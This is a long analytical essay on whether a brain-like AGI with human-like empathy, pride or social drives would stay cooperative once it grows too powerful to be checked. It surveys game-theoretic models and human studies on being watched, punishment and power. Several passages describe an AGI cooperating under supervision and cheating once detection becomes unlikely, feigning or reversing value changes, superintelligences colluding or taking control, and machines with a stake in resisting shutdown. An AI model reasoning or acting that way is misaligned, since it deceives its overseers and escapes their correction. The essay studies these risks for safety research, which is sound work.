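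Waser is right that foresight helps. If the AGI valued each round at 0.99 times the one before, a one-in-99 chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But foresight doesn't help if there is no chance of detection.

Suppose instead that the AGI dislikes harming people, so that each act of cheating has an inner cost of c. With no chance of detection, it gets 5 − c per round from cheating and 3 from cooperating, so a cost of at least 2 keeps it cooperating. (At exactly 2 it has nothing to gain either way.) With some chance of detection, a smaller cost will do, and the condition becomes

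c + 18p ≥ 2.

This creates a problem for testing. An AGI with an inner cost of 1.5 would cooperate as long as its chance of getting caught was at least one in 36. It might behave perfectly for years under ordinary supervision, then start cheating once it became clever enough to bring the chance below that, even though its empathy had not changed and had been too weak all along.

An inner penalty is less useful if it comes from shame at getting caught. If exposure caused the AGI an extra loss of 10, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall only from one in nine to one in 14. If there were no chance of detection, this shame would not deter it at all.

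Outside supervision could also protect the empathy itself. Suppose an AGI experiences its empathy as mere discomfort when it cheats, and would happily delete that discomfort. If nobody could catch it cheating, deleting the discomfort would let it collect 50 instead of 30. With a 20% chance of detection, cheating would be worth only 24.3 even without the discomfort, so the AGI would cooperate either way and have no reason to delete it.

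Detection deters the AGI only if its partners can do something about what they find. Suppose the AGI were strong enough to take what it wanted, and so could get 3 per round in open conflict. It would then gain from cheating even if it were certain to get caught, since 5 followed by 3 forever is worth 32. Fox and Shulman worry about this situation. An inner penalty of 2 per harmful act would still restrain the AGI, as long as force brought in no more than 5 per round.

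The game leaves out unusual temptations. An AGI with an inner penalty of 2 would refuse to cheat for 5, but it might cheat in a round where cheating was worth 500. The game also keeps the AGI's strength constant, whereas a real AGI might be getting stronger. A patient AGI could then have a good reason to cooperate now and cheat later, once nobody could punish it, so the foresight that Waser relies on would only delay the cheating.

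### Whether a supreme AGI would still need others

Waser replies to Fox and Shulman that many different minds do better than a single immense one. He therefore expects sociability eventually to become a stronger drive than sociopathy, even in an AI that nobody can threaten. He adds that speed can leave too little time to detect and correct errors, and that a very large mind may have trouble coordinating its parts. This helps explain his rule that no AI should want to be without equals. He thinks the problems that a member with unrivalled power causes a community far outweigh the benefits, and he compares such a member to a giant corporation or a government captured by a few selfish people.

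He concedes that a badly designed AI could still be sociopathic long enough to be a problem. Even an AGI that valued different points of view might not value ours. It could create a thousand minds that disagreed with one another about physics and engineering but did not care about people. It might also keep some people around for their unusual opinions without letting them decide anything.

A useful creature can be safe beside a much stronger one. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives two examples. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans could eradicate bees but have little reason to, though beekeepers do take their honey.

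Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, works out when a superintelligence would take only part of what people produce. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for anyone to punish, but it wants something people produce, such as zinc. If it takes everything, people will have less reason to produce more. It can do better in the long run by taxing them, which here means taking part of their output every year and giving nothing back.

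For instance, suppose taking everything brings in 10 this year and 2 in every later year, while taxing brings in 6 every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is worth 28 and taxing is worth 60. Taxing is at least as good whenever the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, and so to behave like a "rational autocrat".

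Thompson thinks that people would do somewhat better if there were several superintelligences and they could move from one's territory to another's. They might also have some power over a superintelligence that had only one chance to rob them, because they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on unless it paid them in advance. He concludes that a superintelligence would take everything only if punishment, people's ability to leave, and its own patience all failed at once.

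This depends heavily on people having something to offer. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence that was better than us at mining zinc would have more valuable things to do than mine it. But it could build machines to do the mining, and it might want the land and energy that keep people alive. Horses were useful to people for thousands of years, until engines could do the same work more cheaply. People's threat to produce nothing is also weak if the superintelligence can force them to work.

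Thompson acknowledges that his argument covers slavery as well as taxation. He expects a patient slave-owner to provide food, healthcare and education if doing so increased production. That would be better than extinction, but an AGI that behaved this way would be overriding people for its own ends, so it would not count as ethical even in the modest sense used here.

A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests making an AGI extremely averse to risk, so that it would prefer a small certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. If it valued $500 at 0.99 and control of the universe at 1, it would take the $500 unless it thought a takeover was more than 99% likely to succeed. Byrnes objects that once an AGI can act freely, it can take what it wants without any risk. He also doubts it would care about our $500 if it already had a hundred sources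 of income. The commenter replies that the AGI would be designed to respond to a payment the same way however rich it was, but agrees that a superintelligence acting alone could take over fairly safely. Risk aversion might therefore keep a moderately powerful AGI cooperative, but it would offer little protection from one that was sure of winning.

### Whether pride survives extreme power

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether honesty and helpfulness depend on a slight chance of getting caught. He presents both sides in his 2026 *Notes* as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

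The pessimist starts with a theory popular in Byrnes's professional circles, that people generally act to maximise their future prestige. He considers it partly true. A superintelligence with this motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more intensely than is now possible. On this view, Approval Reward gets people to cooperate because they have comparable power and can catch and shame one another, so it would not make a superintelligence kind to humans.

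The optimist agrees that Approval Reward produces some desires of this sort but says it also produces pride, as when people care how they would look to a cartoon character. The pessimist answers that pride may still need occasional support from real approval and exposure, because people behave badly when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist is not sure how general this is. His counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had a lot of power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is a doubtful example because his government held some political opponents for years without trial, and because he still had to face elections and stronger foreign countries.

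The optimist's better suggestion is to find out why human pride needs this support and design an AGI whose pride doesn't. The pessimist suspects this is impossible, because pride may fade if it keeps updating and become misdirected if it stops. The two sides don't settle this question.

The optimist then considers Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes hates the idea of getting caught in a lie, even when the other person would hardly mind, but annoying someone by disagreeing in public barely troubles him if he is confident he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing by that standard even in private. The optimist adds that an AGI that merely feared getting caught would be dangerous, because it would wait until it had a really good plan.

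Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, "but it's not automatic". They arise only in a certain kind of setup, and he favours pride that grows out of something the AGI already enjoys. He is still unsure how this works in people. A wine lover, for example, admires other wine lovers, but he may also half expect everyone to share his enthusiasm, and enjoy imagining their pleasure when he tells them about a wine. If this depends on a false belief about other people, a sufficiently intelligent AGI would correct the belief and might lose the pride. Byrnes now leans towards explaining it as a kind of interference between thoughts, which involves no mistake, and he thinks pride of that sort would be more likely to last.

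He suggests that pride in compassion can develop in a similar way. Everyone learns from experience that it is good to have compassionate people around, and many then come to take pride in being compassionate themselves. But this seems to require having once needed other people's compassion. An AGI that had been powerful from the start might never learn why anyone would value compassion. Even if pride in compassion can survive extreme power, an AGI may have to develop that pride while still fairly weak.

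The optimist's best evidence is the introspection of one man, Byrnes, who says he is more neurotic than most people. He has also never had the power that would test his honesty. His example still shows that wanting to be honest can feel quite different from being afraid of getting caught, and engineers could look for the same difference in an AGI.

### When company makes conduct worse

Seth Herd, now less optimistic than Byrnes's optimist, no longer trusts the hopeful conclusions of his 2017 paper with Jilk and colleagues, partly because an AGI would not share the social setting in which people behave well. But he explains in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that he only half endorsed those conclusions at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors, so his view has changed less than it might seem.

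Herd thinks that people often behave badly in that setting too. He believes psychopaths help to start some atrocities, but many of the others involved have normal social instincts. They persuade themselves that the victims started it or aren't really human. This lets them keep thinking of themselves as good people while avoiding a dangerous conflict with their peers.

His account raises a problem for any plan that relies on pride. People who take pride in being good have a motive to believe that their victims deserved it, especially if everyone they admire already believes it, while people without that pride don't need the excuse. An AGI with Approval Reward might likewise stay proud of being compassionate while gradually adopting its peers' opinion about who deserves compassion.

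One commenter on the post argues that a language model has no peer group to put this sort of pressure on it, though this is less true of models that work in teams. A solitary AGI would avoid one human failing that this pressure causes, but it would also lack the restraints that people place on one another.

The effect of living among equals also depends on who the equals are. Slaveholders could be scrupulous about paying their debts to one another, because one who cheated his neighbours would soon have nobody to trade with. The people they enslaved had no such protection. A society of AGIs might punish every broken promise between its members and ignore what they did to humans. Waser's rule against AIs without equals and Thompson's competing superintelligences both involve equality among machines. In Thompson's model, competition helps people only because each superintelligence wants what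 people produce, and he notes that the superintelligences might collude.

### Changing values in order to be trusted

An AGI surrounded by others who could harm it might give up some of its original goals to win their trust. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AGI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers realise it may one day become powerful enough to turn them into paperclips, and consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would break the promise as soon as it stopped fearing them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes.

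This change of goal makes sense even to an agent that cares only about paperclips. Suppose that if it keeps its goal, it has a 90% chance of being switched off, but will make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if it survives. Its expected output is 100 tonnes. If a new goal would satisfy the programmers and still let it make 500 tonnes, changing its goal produces more paperclips. Pretending to change would produce 1,000 tonnes if it worked, but if the programmers would switch the agent off on discovering the pretence, really changing its goal is better once the chance of getting caught is above one half.

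Later in the story, the AGI becomes powerful enough to do what it likes, but it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. It came to care about them because it feared them, and the concern has outlasted the fear. People could use a period of rough equality in this way if they insisted on the change while they still had the power to.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The AGI must expect the change to bring better results by its old values, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its values at least partly. The last condition explains how their result can differ from the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. That theorem models an agent whose edits affect only its own later behaviour, so nobody else can see an edit and respond to it.

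A brain-like AGI might struggle to show anyone its learned, unlabelled values. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could rewrite its code to make its values easier to read. That might be a major engineering project for a brain-like system, and people would need a way to check that the readable values were the ones controlling its behaviour.

They would also have to check whether the AGI, despite making a real change, had planted a virus that would later restore its old values. In the story, the reformed AGI worries that its former self did this and erased the memory, so it spends considerable resources searching for the virus. Other agents worry about it too, so the change does less to win their trust.

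Miller and colleagues argue that a good reputation, which might seem a simpler solution, matters less for an agent that can edit itself. It has less to lose if it is caught breaking a promise, because it could change its values to become trustworthy again. Others would also become suspicious of an AGI that refused to edit itself. Miller and colleagues compare it to someone on a first date who declines to cast a spell that would force them to tell the truth.

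An AGI that made itself more trusted would not always become kind. When dividing $100 with someone, it might make itself so averse to getting less than $80 that the other person gave in. It might acquire a taste for revenge to discourage attackers, or commit itself more strongly to carrying out its threats so that it could blackmail people more effectively. It would probably also keep some ability to lie. If it were defending a weak castle and everyone knew it couldn't lie, refusing to say how strong the castle was would reveal the weakness.

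A series of alliances could even reverse the AGI's original goal. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to value both products equally. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it accepted each change voluntarily.

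An AGI that began with compassion for people could lose it by making bargains with AGIs that had none. It could protect its compassion by refusing any change to itself that conflicted with its original values. But potential allies might then trust it less, because they would know that it still acted on those values.

Whether an AGI keeps its values may depend heavily on how many rivals it has and how hard they compete. According to Miller and colleagues, an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent around has no reason to change its values for anyone's benefit, except perhaps to impress equals it expects to meet later in space. If it had a few powerful neighbours, it would probably make some changes. In a world so competitive that doing slightly worse than its peers would be fatal, it might have to give up nearly everything it cared about except survival.

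They illustrate this with a city facing famine. Lord Voldemort destroys the remaining food, then offers to remove the need to eat for the 70% of inhabitants who mutilate themselves the most. Unless the inhabitants agree on a limit, competition pushes nearly everyone either to accept death or to injure themselves almost fatally. AGIs in a similar competition would remove every concern that did not help them win allies and resources. If concern for human welfare did not help, an AGI that spent even 1% of its resources on human welfare could lose to one that spent nothing.

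## What studies of human beings show

Many arguments about brain-like AGI rest on claims about people. Waser cites humans as proof that intelligent creatures learn to cooperate, while Byrnes's pessimist expects people to behave badly once nobody can check them. In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) call all machines psychopaths by default and argue that moral decisions require empathy. Psychologists and economists have tested several of these claims, usually with students and small sums of money.

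### Empathy and fairness

Empathy can make people less fair. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) describes an experiment in which participants heard an interview with Sheri, a fictional girl they believed was real, who was terminally ill and on a waiting list for care. The researchers had asked half of them to imagine her feelings and the other half to stay objective. All of them could then move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. Nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings did so, compared with a third of the others.

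In their other experiment, participants assigned a pleasant task to one person and an unpleasant task to another. Those who felt empathy for one of the two were more likely to give that person the better task instead of choosing fairly, even though they agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral. An AGI with both sympathy and respect for norms could likewise knowingly break a norm to favour someone.

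Batson and colleagues conclude that empathy and the wish to be just are separate motives, which sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes conflict. Decety and Cowell reach a similar view in *Friends or Foes* (2014), a review of research on empathy and morality. They distinguish between sharing someone's emotion, feeling concern for them and taking their perspective, because each affects moral judgment differently and predicts different behaviour. They suggest dropping the word "empathy" because it is too imprecise. Their review does not show that a person could be decent without any of the three.

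Decety's later essay, *Why Empathy Is Not a Reliable Source of Information in Moral Decision Making*, adds that social signals and circumstances change how much empathy we feel, quickly and without our noticing. Gonier and colleagues, who want to build AI around empathy, cite a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson. Theology students walked across a campus, some of them to give a talk on the Good Samaritan, and passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered him help, but only 10% of those running late did. There were only 40 students, so the exact figures mean little. But the late students were presumably no less compassionate by disposition than the others, and an AGI absorbed in an urgent task might also fail to help.

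The Sheri experiment may show the effect of trying to be objective, rather than the effect of adding empathy to a neutral mind. *Balancing Emotional Scales* (Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people given no instructions felt almost the same as people told to empathise. If people empathise by default, the unusual group in Batson's experiment was the objective one, and the experiment shows that deliberately trying to be objective makes people fairer. An AGI with human-like drives would then play favourites by default and would have to learn to be impartial.

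Kahhale and colleagues suspected that in court people sympathise with victims by default and hardly think about how the defendant feels. They examined 918,152 prison records from 21 American states, which had begun at different times to let victims describe their suffering to the court. Sentences for robbery, rape and assault did not change significantly afterwards. The researchers then gave 183 people a police report about a car burglary and assault, and asked them for a sentence. The averages were:

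| What participants read besides the police report | Average sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 years |
| The victim's statement | 6.3 years |
| The defendant's statement | 2.4 years |
| Both statements | 3.2 years |

The victim's statement appears to matter in this table, though one participant who read it recommended 40 years, which raises the average. When the researchers pooled this experiment with a repeat of it, the defendant's statement had by far the stronger effect, although the two statements were about equally emotional. Their explanation is that participants already felt for the victim and had not yet considered the defendant. Empathy for the defendant corrected their one-sided empathy for the victim. An AGI running a hospital would hear constantly from its patients and very little from people waiting for a bed, so it might need to find out how those people were.

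People who are exceptionally generous to strangers seem to tend to be strong in reasoning, empathy or both. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to give wherever their money does the most good, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 ordinary people of similar backgrounds. The effective altruists reported giving away about 16% of their income, the organ donors 10% and the others 4%. Effective altruists tended to reason better and organ donors to have more empathy. Each ability separately predicted more impartial and more effective giving, and the two together often predicted the most. The study measured these abilities without changing them, so it cannot show whether empathy made anybody generous. But its results are evidence against the idea that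 empathy only hinders impartiality.

Attempts to increase generosity by inducing empathy have been less successful. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, participants who did a common perspective-taking exercise gave no more of their own money to the person whose perspective they had taken. The result may differ from Sheri's case because moving her up the list required a sacrifice from other children, not from the participants. A moment of empathy may influence whom people help without making them more willing to give up something of their own.

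### Whether psychopaths understand more than they care

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by lack of remorse, shallow emotions and manipulation. Psychopaths are the usual example of a mind that understands people without caring about them. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* that researchers have often proposed that psychopaths have normal cognitive empathy and lack only affective empathy. Burghart and colleagues add that two meta-analyses have since found deficits in both, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy.

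*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. In groups with more psychopathic traits, affective empathy (sharing others' feelings) was lower by 0.40 standard deviations and cognitive empathy (understanding them) by 0.22. The average member of such a group would score below roughly 66% of other people on affective empathy and 59% on cognitive empathy. The difference between the two kinds is real but modest, and these groups are far from having perfect understanding and no feeling at all.

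Campos and colleagues found the opposite pattern among people who behaved antisocially, whose cognitive empathy was lower by 0.43 and affective empathy by only 0.11. Some harmful behaviour may therefore have more to do with misreading people than with indifference to them. An AGI would probably misread people less, since it could learn to read them from vast amounts of data.

Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?*, doubt that psychopathic people have an empathy deficit. They reviewed 66 studies of people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist, the standard clinical measure, most of them offenders. Of 1,672 reported results, 89% showed no statistically significant link between psychopathy and empathy. One prison study, *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, found almost no relation between psychopathy scores and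 how well inmates could read emotions from photographs of eyes.

Counting significant results is a crude method, because a small study will often miss a small difference. But small samples probably don't explain all the null results, since Larsen and colleagues found slightly more of them in the studies best able to detect an effect. They decided against a meta-analysis because more than a third of the studies had left out necessary statistics. The tests are also flawed. Many are questionnaires, on which a manipulative person can exaggerate their empathy, and Larsen and colleagues note doubts about whether the test that uses photographs of eyes measures empathy properly.

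So the evidence from psychopaths that caring can disappear while understanding stays intact is weaker than most people assume. An AGI could still have understanding without caring, because engineers could leave the caring out.

### Being watched

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would give nothing. Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), a meta-analysis of more than a hundred papers, found that players gave away 28% on average and that 36% gave nothing. Because the stranger usually can't identify the giver, these results look like evidence that people are often decent without the threat of exposure.

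Players may still have been trying to impress the experimenter. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith tested this in 1996 by varying how well the procedure hid players' choices from the experimenters, and players gave less when their choices were better hidden. According to EconPort's summary of the work, *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, this separation played an important part in how people behaved. The researchers thought that less separation reminds people of ordinary life, where people return favours.

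Bohnet and Frey challenged that explanation in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*. They argued that when givers can see who the recipient is, they think of a particular person rather than an unknown individual, and that this makes them kinder even if they expect nothing back. If closeness works by reminding people of consequences, it would not affect an AGI too powerful to suffer any. But if it works by making the other person seem real, it might still help, unless the AGI dealt with people as database records.

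Later experiments found that being observed had less effect than one might expect. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* reports that revealing givers' decisions to recipients did not substantially change what they gave. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) had 355 students divide $10. Some chose anonymously, while others wore numbered lanyards and knew that a whiteboard would display everybody's choices at the end of the session. The students with lanyards felt more observed but did not give more than the anonymous ones.

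Rotella and colleagues also found a hint of a difference between people that this average does not show. Students whom an earlier questionnaire had classed as egoists gave less than the others in private but not in public. The researchers had questionnaire results for only 189 students and call the analysis underpowered. If the finding holds up, it would be a problem for anyone testing an AGI, because observation would improve behaviour most in the systems with the worst motives and make them look like the good ones.

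Across many kinds of experiments, being observed does seem to make people a little kinder. In *Does observability affect prosociality?*, Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. The effect was stronger when real observers were present, when choices had real consequences and when people played repeatedly. It was also stronger in games where cooperation was at stake than in bargaining games. Rotella's students made a single choice in a game that didn't involve cooperation, so the effect may have been harder to detect among them.

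Some researchers have claimed that even a picture of eyes is enough to make people more honest. In the best-known study, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts put a picture of either eyes or flowers above the price list in a university coffee room and changed it every week. People paid almost three times as much for their drinks in weeks with eyes as in weeks with flowers. If this effect were reliable, human honesty would depend partly on a reflex that a picture can trigger, and an AGI without that reflex would lack something that helps keep people honest.

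The effect of images of eyes on generosity has not proved very reliable. Nettle and colleagues (2013) repeated the dictator game with 118 people and found that the eyes made them more likely to give something but did not raise the average gift. Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity*, describes two later meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues. One covered 26 experiments on how much people gave, and the other covered 27 experiments on whether they gave at all. Neither showed an effect.

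In *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (2023), Ruibing Wang, Yunping Wang and colleagues later included other behaviour, such as littering and dishonesty, and found a small effect across 216 results. If 50 people in 100 would do the right thing without the eyes, about 56 would do it with them. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Nettle concedes that the effect is more fragile in economic games than he once thought, but argues that failures in the laboratory do not show whether eyes work in places like the coffee room. His point is fair, although Ruibing Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between types of experiment. At most, pictures of eyes make a slight difference to people who might have acted well or badly without them.

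Together, these experiments favour Byrnes's optimist over his pessimist, because much of people's generosity persists when nobody is watching. But they show this only for small sacrifices, such as giving away $3 of a $10 windfall.

### Punishment

In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) studied 240 students who played a game in groups of four. Each student started a round with 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. If all four put in everything, each finished with 32 tokens. A student who kept everything while the other three put in all their tokens finished with 44.

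In some rounds, students could also pay one token to take three away from another member. The groups changed every round, and no two students met twice, so a punisher would never benefit from the other person's improved behaviour. Students still punished others, mostly those who had contributed little. By the last round with punishment, more than three-quarters of students were contributing at least 15 tokens, whereas by the last round without it, three-quarters were contributing 5 or fewer.

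This is good evidence that people will pay to punish selfishness and that the prospect of punishment keeps others cooperating. It also suggests that, without that prospect, most people's goodwill does not last long when they can see others taking advantage of it.

But people sometimes punish cooperators too. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, students often punished members who had contributed more than they themselves had. Revenge was one likely reason. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Students punished cooperators more in societies where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. AGIs that could punish one another would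 therefore not necessarily enforce cooperation.

These players were also equals, in that everyone could hurt everyone else by the same amount. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players strike back at whoever had punished them. As a result, players punished less and cooperation fell. Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) varied how much a target lost for each token a punisher spent. The less the target lost, the less people contributed. A very powerful AGI would pose both problems, since people could barely hurt it and would have good reason to fear retaliation.

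### Power

Psychologists can't ethically give anyone much power over other people, so they usually study the feeling of having it. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some participants to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others to recall a time when someone had power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of the first group drew it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the second group. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people less inclined to consider another's point of view. The experiment was small, and remembering a time when you had some power over someone is very different from being powerful.

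In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) appointed leaders who decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could choose an option that paid them more but left the group as a whole with less. Among 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In a second experiment, with 240 participants, leaders who scored high on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

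*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by DeCelles and colleagues, is more encouraging. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral was not very important to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was important. Byrnes's optimist hopes pride will have roughly this effect.

The two results may not contradict each other, because being honest differs from seeing oneself as moral. Where they conflict, the experiment with leaders deserves more weight, because its participants repeatedly used real power over other people's money. Neither result is reliable enough to base an AGI's design on.

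Some studies use wealth and status as substitutes for power, and their evidence is mixed. Côté, Piff and Willer (2013) reported in *For whom do the ends justify the means?* that people of higher social class were more willing to harm one person to benefit several, partly because they felt less empathy for that person. When Babcock and colleagues repeated the work in 2017, they did not find the effect in their first attempt but found a pattern consistent with it in their second. In any case, we can learn little from these studies about how someone would behave if nobody could stop them, because rich people still have to obey the law.

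### Changing oneself

People cannot edit their drives, but researchers have asked whether they would want to. In four studies published in 2008 as *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take a drug to improve various traits. Participants were much keener to improve their memory than traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Kindness and empathy were among the traits the fewest people wanted to improve.

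This only partly supports the idea that a mind would protect its compassion, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill, because Riis and colleagues offered people *more* kindness and they declined. Such reluctance would help an AGI that already cared enough about people, but hinder one that needed to care more. It was also easy to overcome. When an advertisement described a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, instead of as enhancing them, the preference for less fundamental improvements disappeared. An AGI proud of its compassion might likewise accept a change to it if the change were described flatteringly enough.

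Goodwin's later study with Sun, *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), did not involve imaginary drugs. They asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their own traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted them to change. Both groups were less interested in changes to honesty, compassion and fairness than in changes to traits like anxiety and productivity, even after the researchers allowed for how good people already were. People's wish to improve morally also depended less on how much room for improvement they had than their wish to improve other traits did. In AI safety terms, human values are fairly stable under reflection, but partly because people do not think their morals need much work.

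What people say about their compassion may differ from what they do when it becomes tiring. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (Cameron et al., 2019), participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards showing people. With one deck, they had to describe the person's appearance, and with the other, they had to feel what the person felt. Across eleven studies, participants chose the empathy deck only about a third of the time, and those who found empathy more demanding avoided it more. They avoided it even when the people pictured were happy, so they were not just protecting themselves from sadness. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of the mother's dial, because participants could turn their empathy down from one card to the next. Most would presumably have refused a pill that made them less compassionate, yet they usually chose not to empathize when only a little effort was at stake.

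It may also be easier to lower empathy than to raise it. In *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, researchers tried to replicate an earlier finding that people felt more empathy for outsiders after reading that empathy is unlimited. Participants who read this felt no more empathy than those who didn't, but reading that empathy is *limited* lowered it on some measures. The effects were small and came from short online exercises. If the same were true of an AGI, though, random influences on its empathy would not cancel out over time.

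None of these participants could edit an innate drive. Someone who repeatedly avoided the empathy deck kept the same capacity for empathy, so even a lifetime of small evasions does not show what would happen to a mind whose evasions permanently changed it. No participant had overwhelming power over everyone else, either. The most powerful were the leaders in Bendahan's study, who controlled what a few other participants earned and were supervised by the researchers who had appointed them.

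## Experiments that build empathy into artificial agents

A few programmers have built pairs of agents that are identical except that only one shares the distress of others. Psychologists cannot run this experiment on people because they cannot switch off a volunteer's compassion. The agents are far simpler than an AGI, but comparing them can at least show whether shared distress makes an agent help.

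In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that an AI needs to be vulnerable, so that things can go badly for it, and to share the feelings of others. Most work on artificial empathy, they object, teaches machines to recognise and display emotions without having anything like them, which they think is likely to produce sociopathic behaviour. Two of them, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had already argued in 2019 that a machine that must keep a virtual body within safe limits gains something like a living creature's stake in its own survival.

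Giving a machine something to lose also gives it a reason to resist being switched off, whether or not it cares about anyone else. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would not require a vulnerable body.

### Sharing another agent's hunger

Man later tested part of the proposal with Naoto Yoshida. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) starts from the observation that capuchin monkeys will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and another, the Partner, has none and cannot act. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step and then stays hungry until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

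The Possessor learns by trial and error, and its reward is any fall in its own discomfort, which is about 3.00 when it is hungry and 0.05 when it is fed. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

- one with no empathy;
- one with cognitive empathy, which could see whether the Partner was hungry;
- one with affective empathy, which could not see this but had half of the Partner's discomfort added to its own;
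- one with both.

Only the versions with affective empathy learned to share food. The Possessor that could see the Partner's hunger but was not affected by it let the Partner starve, as did the one with no empathy. The Possessor with only affective empathy passed food very often because it could not tell when the Partner needed it. The one that could see the Partner's hunger and was also affected by it passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry.

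Cognitive empathy alone was almost certain to fail. A Possessor that passes food instead of eating it runs a 10% risk of going hungry, and without the added discomfort it gets nothing in return. The result confirms that knowing about a need does not motivate an agent to meet it, but it does not show that only shared distress would, because the Partner could not reward or punish the Possessor.

Sharing also required little sacrifice. The Partner's discomfort was added to the Possessor's with a weight of 0.5, so feeding a hungry Partner lowered the Possessor's discomfort by 1.47, while the 10% risk of going hungry raised it by only 0.29 on average. If both agents were hungry, eating lowered the Possessor's discomfort by 2.94 and passing the food lowered it by 1.47, so the Possessor had good reason to feed itself first. Food never ran out, and the experiment did not test whether the Possessor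 would go without so that the Partner could eat.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) reports the same pattern in a fuller set of experiments. In one, the Possessor must carry food along a row of five squares to the Partner. In another, both agents roam a field, and each has a 1-in-2,000 chance per step of an accident that leaves it unable to move. The other agent then has about 300 steps to bring it food before it dies. Agents learned to make these rescues only when they shared each other's discomfort.

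These agents were too short-sighted to be a fair test of Waser's argument about foresight, which roughly predicts that a selfish agent in the field will keep its partner alive because it may need rescuing later. They valued each step at 0.99 times the one before, so a rescue 2,000 steps away was worth practically nothing to them.

Yoshida and Man then removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy level. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers that depended on its energy level. The Possessor learned to infer energy levels from expressions by comparing its own expression with its own energy level, and then applied what it had learned to the Partner. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived on the row of squares, over 20 runs of each version.

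| The Possessor's empathy | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 | 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

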